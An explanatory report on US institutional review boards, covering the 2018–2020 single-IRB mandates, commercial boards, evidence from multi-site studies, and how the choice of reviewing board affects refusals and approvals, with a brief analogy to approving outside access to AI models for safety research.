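# One ethics board or many: the US single IRB mandate, commercial review boards, and access to AI models for safety research

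## What is an institutional review board, and who runs them?

An institutional review board (IRB, or "board") is a committee whose approval researchers need before they start research on people. It can demand changes or refuse approval. In the United States, most boards belong to universities, hospitals and other bodies that do research themselves. A few are separate organisations, some of them companies, that review other people's studies for a fee. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted about 2,300 boards that were reviewing federally regulated research in April 2021 (*Institutional Review Boards*, 2023).

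Traditionally, when a study ran at many hospitals, each hospital's board reviewed it. Federal rules that took effect in 2018 and 2020 now require most federally funded multi-site studies to use one board, which decides for all the sites, and boards compete for the work. People still disagree about whether the change has sped up research and how it has affected the protection of volunteers. Those who decide which outside safety researchers may study advanced AI models now face a similar choice between one approving body and several.

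### Why the boards exist

In 1932 the US Public Health Service and the Tuskegee Institute began studying how syphilis develops. The study enrolled hundreds of African American men, some with the disease and some without. By 1943 penicillin was the standard treatment, but the researchers did not offer it to the infected men. This continued until the Associated Press reported the men's mistreatment in 1972.

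Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974. Any organisation that applied to the federal health department for money to do biomedical or behavioural research on people now had to set up a board to review that research. The requirement applied to each applicant separately, which largely explains why the country ended up with so many boards.

The Act also created a national commission to identify the ethical principles for such research. Its final report, the Belmont Report of 1979, named three. Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves, with extra protection for those whose freedom to decide is limited, such as prisoners. Beneficence means limiting harm and increasing benefit. Justice means sharing the burden of research fairly, so researchers should not keep picking the same group just because its members are easy to reach.

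### Who sits on a board, and what it may decide

The federal regulation *Protection of Human Subjects*, published in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations), requires a board to have at least five members. At least one must be a scientist and at least one a non-scientist. At least one must have no tie to the institution whose research is being reviewed, either personally or through close family, but the other four members of a five-person board may all be its employees. A board that often reviews studies of children or prisoners must consider adding someone who knows those groups. Members with a stake in a study may answer questions about it but may not take part in the review, and outside experts may advise but not vote.

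The members can approve a study, require changes before approving it, or reject it. If they reject it, they must give written reasons and let the researcher reply. They can also send someone to watch how researchers obtain consent. The institution's leaders may block a study that the board has approved, but they cannot approve a study that the board has not approved.

To approve a study, the members must find that it meets a list of criteria, of which four do most of the work:

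- **Risks are as low as they can reasonably be.** The design has to be sound, since a badly designed study exposes people to risk for nothing. Where possible, researchers should use procedures that patients are having anyway, for example by taking a research sample during a routine blood test.
- **The remaining risks are reasonable** when set against any benefit to the participants and the importance of what the study may teach.
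- **Selection is fair**, with particular care over people who are open to pressure.
- **Consent is informed.** Participants get an understandable account of the study, its risks and its benefits before they agree. A board can waive consent, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) explains, if the risk is minimal, the waiver does not harm participants' rights or welfare, and the research would be impracticable without it.

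Where relevant, the members also check the plans for protecting privacy and for monitoring the data for signs of harm.

When applying the second criterion, members should not consider the possible long-range effects of using the study's findings, such as effects on public policy, because their job is to protect the people in the study.

"Reasonable" and "fair" are also matters of judgement, so two careful boards can read the same study plan and disagree.

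### One study, from protocol to follow-up

As a typical example, suppose a cardiologist at a university hospital wants to test an unapproved blood-pressure drug on 200 patients, using a grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. She writes a protocol, which sets out whom she will enrol, what will happen to them and what she will measure. She sends it to the hospital's board with the consent form.

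The first step is to decide how much review a study needs. Some research is exempt, including most anonymous surveys, comparisons of ordinary teaching methods, and brief harmless tasks such as solving puzzles. The federal health department advises that someone other than the researcher should decide whether a study is exempt. Other studies qualify for expedited review, in which one experienced member can act for the whole board. To qualify, a study must be of a type on a published list and carry no more than minimal risk, meaning roughly the risk of daily life or a routine medical examination. The single reviewer can approve a study, but only the full board can reject one.

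The full board meets to review a trial of an unapproved drug. A majority of the members must attend, including a non-scientist, and a majority of those present must vote to approve the trial. Suppose the members think the consent form plays down a side effect, and they see no reason for one of the planned blood tests. They ask for changes, the cardiologist makes them, and the board approves the study. She can begin enrolling patients once the hospital's other offices have finished their reviews and the drug has cleared its separate filing with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

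The board stays involved after that. The cardiologist needs its approval before she changes the trial, for example by raising the dose, unless the change is necessary to remove an immediate danger to a patient. She must report unexpected problems that put people at risk. The board reviews the trial again at least once a year, or more often if the risks warrant it. It can suspend or end its approval if she ignores its conditions or if patients suffer unexpected serious harm. It must then promptly tell her, the hospital and the federal authorities why.

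### Two sets of federal rules

The cardiologist's trial falls under two legal regimes at once, because of who is paying for it and because of what it tests.

The Common Rule covers research that a participating federal agency carries out, funds or otherwise regulates. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and 15 other departments and agencies adopted it in 1991 and revised it substantially in 2017. Agencies have to sign on one by one, and AmeriCorps, the federal volunteering agency, did so only in October 2024 (*Protection of Human Subjects*, 2024). An institution that receives funding from a participating agency must promise in writing to follow the rule and must certify that a board has approved each study that needs approval. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), part of HHS, oversees HHS-funded research, as well as institutions that choose to apply the Common Rule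 to all their research, whoever funds it.

FDA's rules cover experiments with drugs, medical devices and other products that FDA regulates, including infant formula and food additives, if the results are meant to support an application to the agency. The rules apply regardless of who funds the research. The current version, in the eCFR's *Institutional Review Boards*, dates from 1981, when FDA extended board review to research outside institutions, such as trials in private doctors' offices. Independent boards developed partly to serve these doctors, who often had no board of their own.

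FDA also has considerable power over companies. It can stop a board from approving new studies, halt enrolment in existing ones, or disqualify the board. If it disqualifies a board, it can refuse to consider data from trials that board reviewed, which could make a trial worthless to a company that ran it to get a drug onto the market.

| Example of a study | Common Rule | FDA rules |
|---|---|---|
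| NIH-funded comparison of two talking therapies | Yes | No |
| Drug company's trial of its own new drug | No | Yes |
| NIH-funded trial of a new drug | Yes | Yes |
| Privately funded trial of a new surgical technique | No | No |

As the last row shows, neither set of rules requires a board to approve a study of an operation if no federal agency pays for the study and it tests no FDA-regulated product, even though an operation can be far more dangerous than a pill. State law may still require approval, and many institutions send such studies to a board as a matter of policy.

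Being subject to both regimes causes few problems for a study, because the rules on membership, voting and the main approval criteria are nearly identical. The Common Rule generally no longer requires yearly re-review of studies that qualified for expedited review or have reached data analysis, but FDA still requires a review every year. FDA also has far fewer exemptions, chiefly emergency use of an experimental product and taste tests of food.

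Congress told HHS in 2016 to harmonise the two sets of rules as far as possible. FDA published proposals in September 2022, but its main harmonising rule was still not final in April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. FDA's companion proposal, which would require a single board for studies at several institutions, was also unfinished when the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) reviewed the government's plans that summer. The Common Rule may also change. HHS has given notice of a revision that would redefine "undue influence" on vulnerable participants, according to *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026), a newsletter article hostile to the idea.

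Neither agency inspects many boards. GAO found that OHRP aimed for three or four routine inspections a year, while FDA averaged 133 inspections of all kinds a year between the 2010 and 2021 fiscal years. Inspectors check whether a board follows the regulations, but neither agency had tried to measure whether boards' reviews keep people safer. After GAO pressed them on this, the agencies gathered expert advice in 2023 and 2024 but, as GAO later recorded, introduced no new measures. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to know which kind of board does the better job, because the harm a good review prevents leaves no record and is harder to measure than speed or cost.

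### The kinds of board, and who pays for them

An institutional board is one run by a university, hospital, government agency or other body that conducts research. An independent board has no tie to any organisation that conducts or sponsors research. Some independent boards are non-profit, but the most relevant to this report are commercial boards, which operate for profit.

GAO sorted the 2,303 boards in the April 2021 registry by type. Universities, including their medical centres, ran 56% of them. Independent boards made up 2%, or 47 boards under 31 organisations. GAO estimated that only 19 of those organisations still ran independent boards at the time of its review. Roughly two-fifths belonged to hospitals and other health care organisations, government bodies such as the Department of Veterans Affairs, and private bodies such as research foundations. The percentages are approximate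 because the registry does not record a board's type, so GAO's staff inferred it from names, addresses and websites. They also left out 1,130 registered US boards that had reported no federally regulated studies.

The number of boards of each type is a poor measure of how much research they review, because one registered board may meet every day and another far less often. In 2021, the 2% of boards that are independent reviewed 48% of the research in FDA's data on investigational drugs, after years of growth and mergers.

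The two kinds of board are funded differently. A university or hospital pays for its own board, usually out of its general budget and the overhead it collects on grants, and many also charge companies to review their trials. Most members are unpaid and fit the reading around their main jobs as professors, doctors or hospital staff. Independent boards are funded by fees, which in a drug trial normally come from the sponsor (the company or body that initiated the study). These fees let them pay their members, hire more staff and meet at least weekly. Federal money can also fund them, since NIH made clear in 2016 that a grant may cover the fees of a board that reviews for all of a study's sites.

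A board paid by the applicant may have a reason to please the applicant. A university's board also faces financial pressure, because the university gets the grant money only if the research goes ahead.

### What the institution checks for itself

A study needs a board's approval, but it usually needs more than that. The board is one part of an institution's human research protection programme. Other parts judge whether the science is worth doing, look for researchers' financial conflicts of interest, monitor safety during the study and audit compliance. A radiation safety committee usually reviews protocols that involve extra X-rays or radioactive tracers. A contracts office agrees with the sponsor who pays for what, who owns the data and who covers the treatment of an injured participant. Someone must also confirm that the staff have had their training.

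These jobs can overlap. University boards sometimes try to improve a study's design, though their task is to decide whether the study as written would harm people. GAO cites this as one possible reason they are slow. The jobs are still legally distinct, and the government treats them as separate sources of delay. When HHS announced a drive to speed up clinical trials in June 2026, it planned discussions on both hospital contracting and IRB reform, according to Ropes & Gray.

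The distinction matters most when a hospital hands its ethical review to an outside board. The hospital still handles the contract, the radiation check and the training records, and under the Common Rule it remains responsible for the welfare of the people it enrols. A trial can have the board's approval and still wait weeks for the contracts office to sign.

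## What happened when every site's board reviewed the same study?

Before the mandate, federal rules already allowed one board to review a study for all its sites, but few hospitals used this option. When HHS (2011) first asked for comments on changing this, it described single studies that had gone through hundreds of reviews. If one board asked for a change and the investigators adopted it for the whole study, they had to send the revised protocol back to all the other boards, which could take many months.

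Most of the evidence comes from researchers who submitted a study to every site's board and recorded the time and effort it took. They are not neutral, and researchers whose approvals arrived promptly have less reason to write a paper about it. Their records are still useful because they often sent every board the same protocol, so differences in the boards' responses could not be due to the study itself.

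### Seventeen boards and one hypertension study

Laura Petersen, who directed a Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) research centre in Houston, wanted to know whether bonuses would make doctors follow guidelines on high blood pressure more closely. Her team planned to divide VA medical centres into four groups, with bonuses going to individual physicians, to groups of staff, to both, or to nobody.

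Petersen applied to 17 sites. Fourteen eventually approved the study, and all 14 judged it minimal risk. The process took 115 submissions and more than 27 months. In Relias Media's *Quality improvement study hampered by IRB concerns*, Petersen said the staff time cost nearly $170,000, or about $10,000 per board, not counting her own salary or those of the lead investigators at the sites.

Some boards objected to the bonuses themselves. One wrote that it is unethical to pay people for doing what their job already requires, and another compared the bonuses to finder's fees. Others wanted the team to notify patients, although the doctors were the research subjects. The team offered to put up flyers in the clinics, but one board insisted on telling each patient individually. Petersen's team feared that this would bias the results and reveal which doctors were taking part. That board finally rejected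 the study because it considered the risk to patients too great, although another board had approved it by expedited review.

It was reasonable for the boards to ask whether it is ethical for money to influence how a doctor treats a patient, even though Medicare was already paying such bonuses. But a study cannot be both minimal risk and too dangerous to run, so at least one of those two boards misjudged it.

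The process also changed what the study could show. Petersen wanted results that applied to rural and community hospitals, where much ordinary care takes place. The sites that remained were more likely to be academic centres and specialty hospitals, which see more complicated cases.

### One protocol, many answers

Jerry Goldman and Martin Katz ran the most direct test of boards' judgement in 1982, by sending protocols with known flaws to 32 boards at major universities with medical colleges. Each board received the same three protocols, all of which had serious ethical problems, a flawed scientific design and an incomplete consent form. Twenty-two boards took part. According to the National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations*, a substantial number approved the flawed designs. The boards objected fairly consistently to the consent forms but identified different defects in them.

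The chair of one of those boards replied that judging a study's design was not a board's job. So some of the boards that approved a bad design may have seen the flaw but thought it was someone else's responsibility.

*Variability among institutional review boards' decisions* (2001) examined a real trial, whose patients were much sicker than those in most of this research. Sixteen hospitals were comparing two ways of ventilating people with acute lung injury, one of which used smaller breaths than usual. All 16 boards reviewed the same protocol. One waived informed consent, five let researchers obtain it by telephone, and three allowed prisoners to enrol. Thirteen of the 16 approved consent forms lacked at least one element that federal regulations require, and two lacked four.

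Waiting times varied at least as much as decisions. At 68 hospitals that reviewed the same study, approval took from 1 to 303 days, according to Relias Media's *IRB differences hamper multicenter trials*. Expedited review took longer than full-board review at these hospitals, with a median of 30 days compared with 25.

Boards spent much of their effort on wording. *Institutional review board variability in minimal-risk multicenter urogynecology studies* (2012) reported that boards required changes to 71% of the consent forms and 28% of the protocols, but classed none of the changes as substantive. Full-board approval took between 13 and 81 days.

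In another project, nine boards and the research team exchanged more than 15,000 pages without substantially changing the study's procedures. *The Cost of Institutional Review Board Procedures in Multicenter Observational Research* concludes that the exchange had no discernible effect on the protection of participants. That is plausible, but the study was observational and carried little risk, so even an excellent board might have found nothing important to change.

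The paperwork also continued after the first approval. Researchers on four related VA projects about depression care report in *Human subjects protection issues in QUERI implementation research* that they submitted more than 100 applications, amendments and renewals to 13 boards in six years. In *IRB challenges in multisite studies*, McCausland, Haigh and colleagues (2024) describe a similar burden in Ireland, where they had to apply to several local boards for a study of ageing among people with intellectual disabilities.

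### A study that went smoothly

Review by many boards could also be quick. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) reports on STAR-2, a study in which 716 nurses at 14 hospitals used pocket cards to record things that went wrong in their routine work. Approval took an average of 14.3 working days, with a standard deviation of 5.7, and no board asked for a revision or a second submission. Twelve hospitals obtained approval through expedited review and two through full board review. Twelve boards wanted written consent, while two accepted spoken consent.

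The team had prepared carefully. A coordinating centre in San Antonio first obtained approval from its own university's board. It then sent every hospital a kit containing the protocol, model answers for the local board's application form and a sample consent form. Its staff also helped answer boards' questions, including two about database security.

Patel and colleagues credit the kit for the quick approvals. It probably helped, but they had no comparison group of hospitals without one. STAR-2 was also easy to approve because the nurses reported anonymously and the researchers had no contact with patients. Petersen proposed paying doctors to change how they treated patients, which gave a board far more to debate.

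The boards also accounted for only a small part of the wait. After receiving the kit, hospitals took an average of 45.1 working days to apply to their board, and after approval they took another 29.9 to start. Board review itself took about 16% of the total, or roughly three weeks out of eighteen. The true share is somewhat higher, since staff must have spent part of those 45 days filling in the board's forms.

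### Why one slow board is enough

STAR-2's 14 days is the average wait for one board, while Petersen's 27 months is the time until the whole trial could begin, which depends on the slowest approvals. As a study adds boards, its longest wait tends to grow even if no board gets slower.

Suppose each board has a 10% chance of taking more than 90 days, and that delays at different boards are independent. The chance that all 17 boards finish in time is 0.9^17, or about 17%, so the chance that at least one is late is about 83%. With five boards, it would be 41%. To reduce the risk for 17 boards to 10%, each board could be late only about once in 160 studies.

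These figures are illustrations, not estimates of how real boards behave. In practice, an awkward protocol is likely to slow many boards at once. If every board were late on the same studies, the chance of a delay would stay at 10% however many boards there were. Researchers can also open a study site by site, so a late board holds up only its own hospital. That is harder in a trial like Petersen's, where the team must know which hospitals are taking part before dividing them into groups.

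The same arithmetic applies to mistaken refusals. If each board had a 5% chance of wrongly refusing a sound study, one sent to 17 boards would have a 58% chance of at least one wrongful refusal. *Frustration with IRB Bureaucracy & Despotism* (Getz, 2011) describes how 12 boards reviewed a general brochure about the risks and benefits of joining a clinical trial. All of them suggested changes, but only one rejected it, on the grounds that the word "hope" was coercive. Getz chaired the charity that wrote the brochure, so he was hardly impartial.

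### Do more reviewers catch more flaws?

The delay might be worth it if 17 boards catch dangers that one would miss. Suppose each board independently has a probability *p* of noticing a particular flaw. The chance that all *n* boards miss it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one notices is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If each board catches 20% of flaws, 17 boards together catch about 98%.

But when one board notices a flaw, this protects people at the other sites only if their boards hear about it. The table shows how much the result depends on the assumptions for a study with 17 sites and boards that each catch 20% of flaws on average. These numbers are again invented for illustration.

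| Arrangement | Chance that at least one board catches the flaw | Average share of sites that fix it |
|---|---|---|
| 17 independent boards, and every finding reaches every site | 98% | 98% |
| 17 boards that all overlook the same half of flaws, and every finding reaches every site | 50% | 50% |
| 17 independent boards, and each finding stays at its own site | 98% | 20% |
| One board for all 17 sites | 20% | 20% |

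**Boards may make the same mistakes.** In the second row, half of all flaws are of a kind that no board notices, and each board catches 40% of the rest. Each board still catches 20% of all flaws on average, but adding boards can never raise the total caught above 50%. Members of different boards read the same regulations and often have similar training, so they probably miss some of the same flaws.

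Consent forms should be readable at about the level of an American eighth-grader, who is 13 or 14. The ventilation trial's 16 forms had each been reviewed, yet they ranged from grade 8.2 to grade 13.4, so even the easiest was slightly too hard.

**Other sites may not learn of a flaw that one board finds.** The third row weakens the case for many boards the most. Almost every flaw is noticed by at least one board, but only the sites whose own board noticed it will fix it, so the average participant is no safer than with one board. A single board carries a different kind of risk, because it protects either all 17 sites or none of them, while 17 separate boards will usually protect a few.

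Researchers described several barriers of this kind. In the project that generated 15,000 pages, the nine boards would not communicate with each other, and the coordinating centre often could not contact their staff directly. In STAR-2, when a board required a change, the coordinating centre's standing procedure was to make it only at that board's hospital. If the change improves a consent form, it at least helps the patients at that site. But one hospital alone cannot fix a flaw in the shared design, because all the sites have to follow the same protocol.

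Jerry Menikoff, then the director of OHRP, raised this problem in a 2010 editorial. As Getz summarises it, individual boards feel powerless to change a protocol. When a board has serious concerns about the design, it usually leaves the study or the sponsor drops that board, and the other sites carry on as before. In effect, a sponsor that proceeds this way selects for boards that missed a danger another board saw.

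A board's findings can reach other sites if someone takes responsibility for passing them on. STAR-2's boards were concerned about supervisors' role in asking their own nurses for consent. The coordinating centre worked with the sites and added a rule to the kit that kept supervisors out of the process at every hospital. But under the federal rules, when a change applied to the whole study, every board had to review the new version. Investigators could keep a correction local, or adopt it everywhere and wait for another round of approvals.

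**Each board may leave the work to the others.** Menikoff also argued that when many boards review the same study, none feels fully responsible for it. *Resources to assist in the transition to a single IRB model* (Hahn, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2019) credits his editorial with suggesting that duplicate review might be ethically problematic as well as inefficient, since it could expose participants to undue risk.

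How much a loss of care matters depends on whether boards learn of each other's findings. If they do, 17 careless boards can still outperform one careful board. Each board's chance of catching a flaw would have to fall from 20% to about 1.3% before the 17 together did no better than a single board at 20%. If findings stay local, any loss of care makes participants less safe, because other boards' findings cannot make up for it. Menikoff's argument is therefore much stronger when barriers keep boards from sharing findings. It is also hard to test. The boards that kept sending Petersen's study back do not seem to have left the work to others, though a board can be very busy with details and still miss the main danger.

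### From complaint to compulsion

HHS used both the practical and the ethical argument in 2011. In *Regulatory Changes in ANPRM*, a table comparing existing rules with possible new ones, it said there was very little evidence that review by many boards protected people better, and that spreading responsibility might even weaken protection. The first point is fair, but there was also little evidence that one board protected people better. Most of the studies described here carried minimal risk, and none compared rates of harm to participants under one board and under many. The case for change was much stronger on delay and wasted effort than on safety.

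STAR-2's organisers urged all 14 hospitals to accept the San Antonio board's approval, but only one did. One reason for this reluctance, according to HHS, was that OHRP enforced the rules through the hospital, so a hospital that gave up its own review could still be blamed when an outside board broke the rules. HHS therefore proposed to hold outside boards directly accountable at the same time as it made single-board review compulsory.

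After HHS issued a fuller proposal in 2015, critics warned in *Unpacking the NPRM*, on the blog of the research ethics association PRIM&R, that moving review to another institution or a commercial board could also diffuse responsibility. A hospital that no longer reviews its own research may come to treat the ethics of that research as someone else's concern. This is as plausible as Menikoff's argument, and the studies of local review could not settle which is right, because almost every hospital in them had kept its own board.

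HHS had also asked in 2011 who should choose the single board, and how to stop applicants from picking one that would approve a study without proper scrutiny.

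## What do the single-board rules require, and who picks the board?

Two federal rules require a single ethics board, and both leave most of the choice of board to the applicant. In June 2016, NIH issued a policy for the studies it funds, which took effect on 25 January 2018. The revised Common Rule extended the requirement to other federal funders, for studies that a board first approved on or after 20 January 2020. Neither rule covers trials that drug companies fund without federal money. FDA proposed a rule for those trials in 2022 but has not finalized it.

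### The NIH policy

The policy applies when two or more sites in the United States follow the same protocol. NIH (2016) applied it to grants, contracts and the agency's in-house research. It excludes foreign sites, fellowships, career development awards and research exempt from board review. It also excludes studies in which the sites play different roles, such as when a hospital treats the patients and a university analyses their scans.

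The applicant picks the board and is responsible for making sure it is qualified. Applicants originally had to submit a plan for using a single board. The scientists who score grant applications did not judge the plan, but staff at the NIH institute funding the study could raise questions about the chosen board. NIH's current guidance, *Single IRB for Multi-Site or Cooperative Research*, only requires applicants to name the board before NIH makes the award.

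Some commenters on the draft policy asked NIH to set minimum criteria for boards, such as accreditation or a clean compliance record, and one wanted applicants to justify their choice of board. NIH promised advice on selecting a board but left the decision with applicants.

The NIH policy also lets applicants charge the additional cost of single-board review to the study's budget as a direct cost, if they justify it and account for such costs consistently. Direct costs, such as a research nurse's salary, belong to one project. Universities usually pay for their boards out of indirect costs, which cover overhead. Under this rule, a university can charge for reviewing on behalf of other sites, and an applicant can use grant money to hire a commercial board.

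The other sites sign reliance agreements and tell the board about their local context. They still have to obtain consent, follow the protocol and report problems. A site may also run its own ethical review, but it can't use NIH funds to pay for it.

NIH grants an exception to its single-board rule if a federal, state or tribal law, regulation or policy prohibits review by the proposed board. Any other request needs a "compelling justification", and NIH does not accept the cost of single-board review as one. It describes exceptions as rare.

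### The Common Rule provision

The Common Rule provision, 45 CFR 46.114(b), applies more broadly. Each agency has its own copy of the text. The Energy Department's version, eCFR's *Cooperative Research*, requires any US institution engaged in cooperative research to rely on one board's approval for the part of the study done in the United States. Cooperative research means any project under the Common Rule that involves more than one institution, even if the sites follow different protocols. OHRP (2022) noted in draft guidance that the requirement does not apply to exempt research.

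The agency that funds or conducts the study can name the board. Otherwise, the lead institution proposes one for the agency to accept or reject. The other sites have no formal say in the choice, although they can decline to join the study. They may also conduct their own additional review, but it has no standing under the Common Rule.

The single-board rule has two exceptions. The first applies when a law requires more than one board, including a law passed by the governing body of an American Indian or Alaska Native tribe. The second applies when the federal agency supporting or conducting the study decides and records that a single board is not appropriate for the particular context. HHS has used the second exception for whole groups of studies. Its *Single IRB Exception Determinations* lists one decision from November 2019 and another from October 2020 that covered certain research during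 the COVID-19 emergency.

The agencies published the final rule, *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), in the Federal Register in January 2017, but institutions did not have to comply with its single-board requirement until January 2020.

### Where the two rules differ

The table assumes that no study is exempt and that a board first approved each one in 2024, unless the table gives another date.

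| Example of a study | NIH policy | Common Rule provision |
|---|---|---|
| NIH-funded trial of one drug at ten hospitals | Yes | Yes |
| Young doctor's survey at two hospitals, on an NIH career development award | No | Yes |
| NIH-funded study that treats pregnant women at one hospital and follows their babies at another | No | Yes |
| Energy Department study of workers' health at three universities | No | Yes |
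| NIH-funded trial at ten hospitals, submitted in 2018, approved in 2019 and kept under the old Common Rule | Yes | No |
| Drug company's trial at 40 hospitals, with no federal money | No | No |

The study of mothers and babies adapts an example from HHS's advisory committee on research protections (SACHRP). In 2018 the committee suggested that such a study might be safer with two boards, one expert in obstetrics and the other in newborns. A board that mostly reviews research on adults can consult a paediatrician, but one adviser may not know enough to judge a complicated protocol.

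The differences also affect which studies can get an exception. NIH considers exception requests only for studies that fall outside the Common Rule provision. It could approve exceptions to that provision during the COVID-19 emergency, but lost that authority when the emergency ended in May 2023. Since nearly every new trial under the NIH policy also falls under the Common Rule, the "compelling justification" route now mainly helps studies that boards first approved before 2020.

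### The dispute over making it compulsory

NIH published its draft single-board policy in December 2014, three years after HHS's consultation and well before the Common Rule revision was finished. NIH received 167 comments. Researchers, scientific societies and patient groups mostly supported the plan. Universities and their boards often liked the aim, but many wanted single-board review to stay voluntary. Both sides had a stake, since researchers had to wait for approvals and universities would have to reorganise their boards.

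Supporters described the delays and rewording that earlier studies had documented. They said that when boards change a protocol at some sites but not others, the differences can skew the combined results. They also thought the burden of multiple reviews was pushing researchers towards smaller, simpler studies. Some argued that local boards had gradually come to protect their institutions from lawsuits and bad publicity, and that an outside board would concentrate on the participants.

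Opponents replied that a distant board would not know the local population or which investigators had conflicts of interest. Universities had also built other checks around their own board's review, so moving that review elsewhere could disrupt those checks. And because each study could have a different board, an institution might have to deal with hundreds of boards.

SACHRP sided with the universities in April 2015, calling a mandate "premature" in its *Recommendations Regarding the Draft NIH Policy*. The committee pointed out that NIH had cited only one paper, from 2010, to show that single-board review was more cost-effective. That paper was about the National Cancer Institute's central board, a permanent body that reviews cancer trials for many hospitals. Under NIH's proposal, by contrast, one university's board might review one study for other universities and rely on another board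 for the next.

The committee also doubted that boards were the main cause of delay. It thought they added only modestly to the time between planning a study and recruiting participants, which fits what happened in STAR-2. The reviewing institution would need software that could track many outside sites, and universities' existing systems could not exchange data. Even established central boards had struggled. The committee had heard that the VA's central board found it hard to track studies across its own hospitals. The cancer board had delayed reviews by repeatedly asking investigators to fix margins and hyperlinks.

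SACHRP wanted NIH to gather evidence first, including from NeuroNEXT, a neurology trial network that already had to use a single board. In the meantime, it suggested, NIH could offer extra money to applicants who volunteered to use one.

NIH kept the scope it had proposed but, to address criticism, widened the exceptions, let grants cover the additional costs and promised model agreements. It also postponed the start from May 2017 to January 2018. NIH argued that boards freed from redundant reviews could spend more time on studies at their own institution. It expected the difficulties to be short-lived and promised to watch for any loss of protection.

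In 2017, the agencies behind the Common Rule also concluded that merely encouraging single-board review would not produce "substantive positive change". FDA's experience gives that view some support. FDA had allowed shared review since 1981 and recommended it in 2006, yet institutions remained reluctant, according to its *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research* (2022). The Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative, a public-private partnership, found that institutions worried about the outside board's quality and compliance, and tended to confuse the board's ethical review with the institution's other duties.

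But permission and advice are weaker incentives than the extra money SACHRP had proposed, so the slow uptake does not show that paying those who volunteered to use a single board would have failed. SACHRP was also right that the evidence was thin, because the cost study NIH relied on examined a different arrangement from the one NIH required nationwide.

### Trials that drug companies pay for

Industry funds most trials of FDA-regulated products, so neither rule applies to them. FDA proposed its own single-board requirement in September 2022, as part of the harmonisation that Congress ordered in a 2016 law. That law also dropped a requirement that a local board review each medical device trial, which had been an obstacle to single-board review.

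The proposal has four exceptions:

- studies for which a law requires more than one board;
- studies of a highly specialised product, if the relevant expertise is scattered among a few sites and none of their boards can review for all of them;
- studies of drugs already on the market that do not need an investigational new drug application, the filing a company normally makes before testing a drug on people;
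- certain lower-risk studies of medical devices.

FDA reasoned that the last two kinds of study rarely bring a new product to patients sooner, so setting up reliance agreements for them might not be worthwhile. The exemption is debatable because researchers have documented the waste of duplicate review mostly in low-risk research. But studies such as Petersen's and STAR-2 tested no drug or device, so they provide little evidence about the studies FDA wants to exempt.

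The agency also asked whether to exempt studies with five or fewer sites, another of SACHRP's suggestions. A study with only two or three sites has few duplicate reviews to remove, but the sites still have to negotiate an agreement. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that commenters wanted more flexibility and a closer match with the Common Rule.

FDA's central estimate was that the rule would save about $453 million a year and cost about $78 million. The savings could range from $117 million to $1 billion, but even the lowest figure exceeds the central estimate of the cost. To show the benefit of a single board, FDA cited research on trials that had paused for a major protocol change. Sites using the National Cancer Institute's central board reopened in less than 48 hours on average, while sites using their local boards took 40.5 days. Like the paper NIH had cited, this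 research is about one permanent board with its own network of hospitals.

The proposal differs most from the Common Rule in that it doesn't specify who picks the board. Most of these trials have no federal funder to accept or reject a choice, and FDA said it was unaware of difficulties in selecting boards that would justify a rule. In practice, the sponsor would usually choose, since a company that applies to FDA to test a new drug must already identify the reviewing board in its application.

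Almost four years later, in June 2026, HHS published a plan to stop early drug trials from moving to countries such as China and Australia. According to HHS's *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), requirements such as board approval and contract negotiation can together add up to 13 months before the first patient enrols. HHS wrote that FDA was "considering rulemaking" to require a single board, although FDA had already published a full proposal. BioCentury's *Tracking FDA’s TrialBlazer reforms* (2026) noted that the change would need formal rulemaking, which can take more than a year.

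Other parts of the plan have moved faster. *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research* (Wu, 2026) reported in September that FDA had started a pilot pairing drugmakers with research institutions to get new medicines into human testing sooner. FDA intends to use the pilot to look for ways to speed up board review, but this is separate from the single-board rule. Representative Jake Auchincloss also planned to introduce a bill in the autumn that would write parts of the plan into law (Office of Rep. Auchincloss, 2026). He hoped to attach it to legislation on FDA's user fees that must pass or be extended by October 2027.

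FDA does not appear to have issued a final single-board rule as of early December 2026. If it keeps the timetable in its proposal, the requirement would start a year after the final rule is published and apply only to studies that boards approve from then on. Until then, a company's trial at 40 hospitals can go through 40 boards. Sponsors can choose to use a single board instead, and the think tank IFP says university sites in industry trials routinely accept an independent board's review.

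### One board per study, but many to choose from

The mandate reduces the number of boards that review a study to one, but it doesn't limit how many boards an applicant can choose among. Two similar trials at the same ten hospitals can go to different boards, and neither board has authority over the other's trial. The United States therefore has no single national board that controls whether research on people can proceed, even when the government funds it.

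FDA's proposal treats "central IRB" and "single IRB" as synonyms, and IFP describes the NIH policy as requiring "a single central IRB". These terms could wrongly suggest one office for the whole country.

Some people who commented on NIH's draft policy wanted it to set up one central board for all the multi-site studies it funds, modelled on the National Cancer Institute's. This would have put large and small institutions on an equal footing, since many small ones lack the staff to review for others. NIH instead left the choice of board to applicants.

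The two numbers can combine in four ways:

| | The applicant cannot choose the board | The applicant can choose among boards |
|---|---|---|
| **Several boards review the study** | Petersen's hypertension trial, which went to the board responsible for each of its 17 VA sites | A company's drug trial at 20 private clinics, if each doctor hires an independent board |
| **One board reviews the study** | A cancer trial that its funder sends to the National Cancer Institute's central board | An NIH-funded trial at ten universities, whose lead university proposes its own board, another university's or a commercial one |

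Real cases are less clear-cut. Petersen could not choose a site's board, but she could have chosen other sites. The lead university can choose a board only if that board is willing to take on the work and NIH does not object. The cancer board comes closest to being a gatekeeper, but only for the trials assigned to it.

Who picks the board matters most when boards disagree. Suppose a study is dangerous and each board, judging independently, has a 20% chance of refusing it. If the funder assigns one board, that is the chance the study is refused. If the applicant can take a refused study to a second board, the chance that both refuse it is 4%, and with a third board the chance that all three refuse it is below 1%. Sound studies also benefit from a second attempt. If each board wrongly refuses 5% of them, again independently, a second attempt lowers the chance of a final refusal from 5% to 0.25%.

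These numbers are invented, and a second board that knew about the first refusal would probably review the study more closely. Still, the example shows that letting applicants choose the board can correct a mistaken refusal but not a mistaken approval, because nobody takes an approved study to another board.

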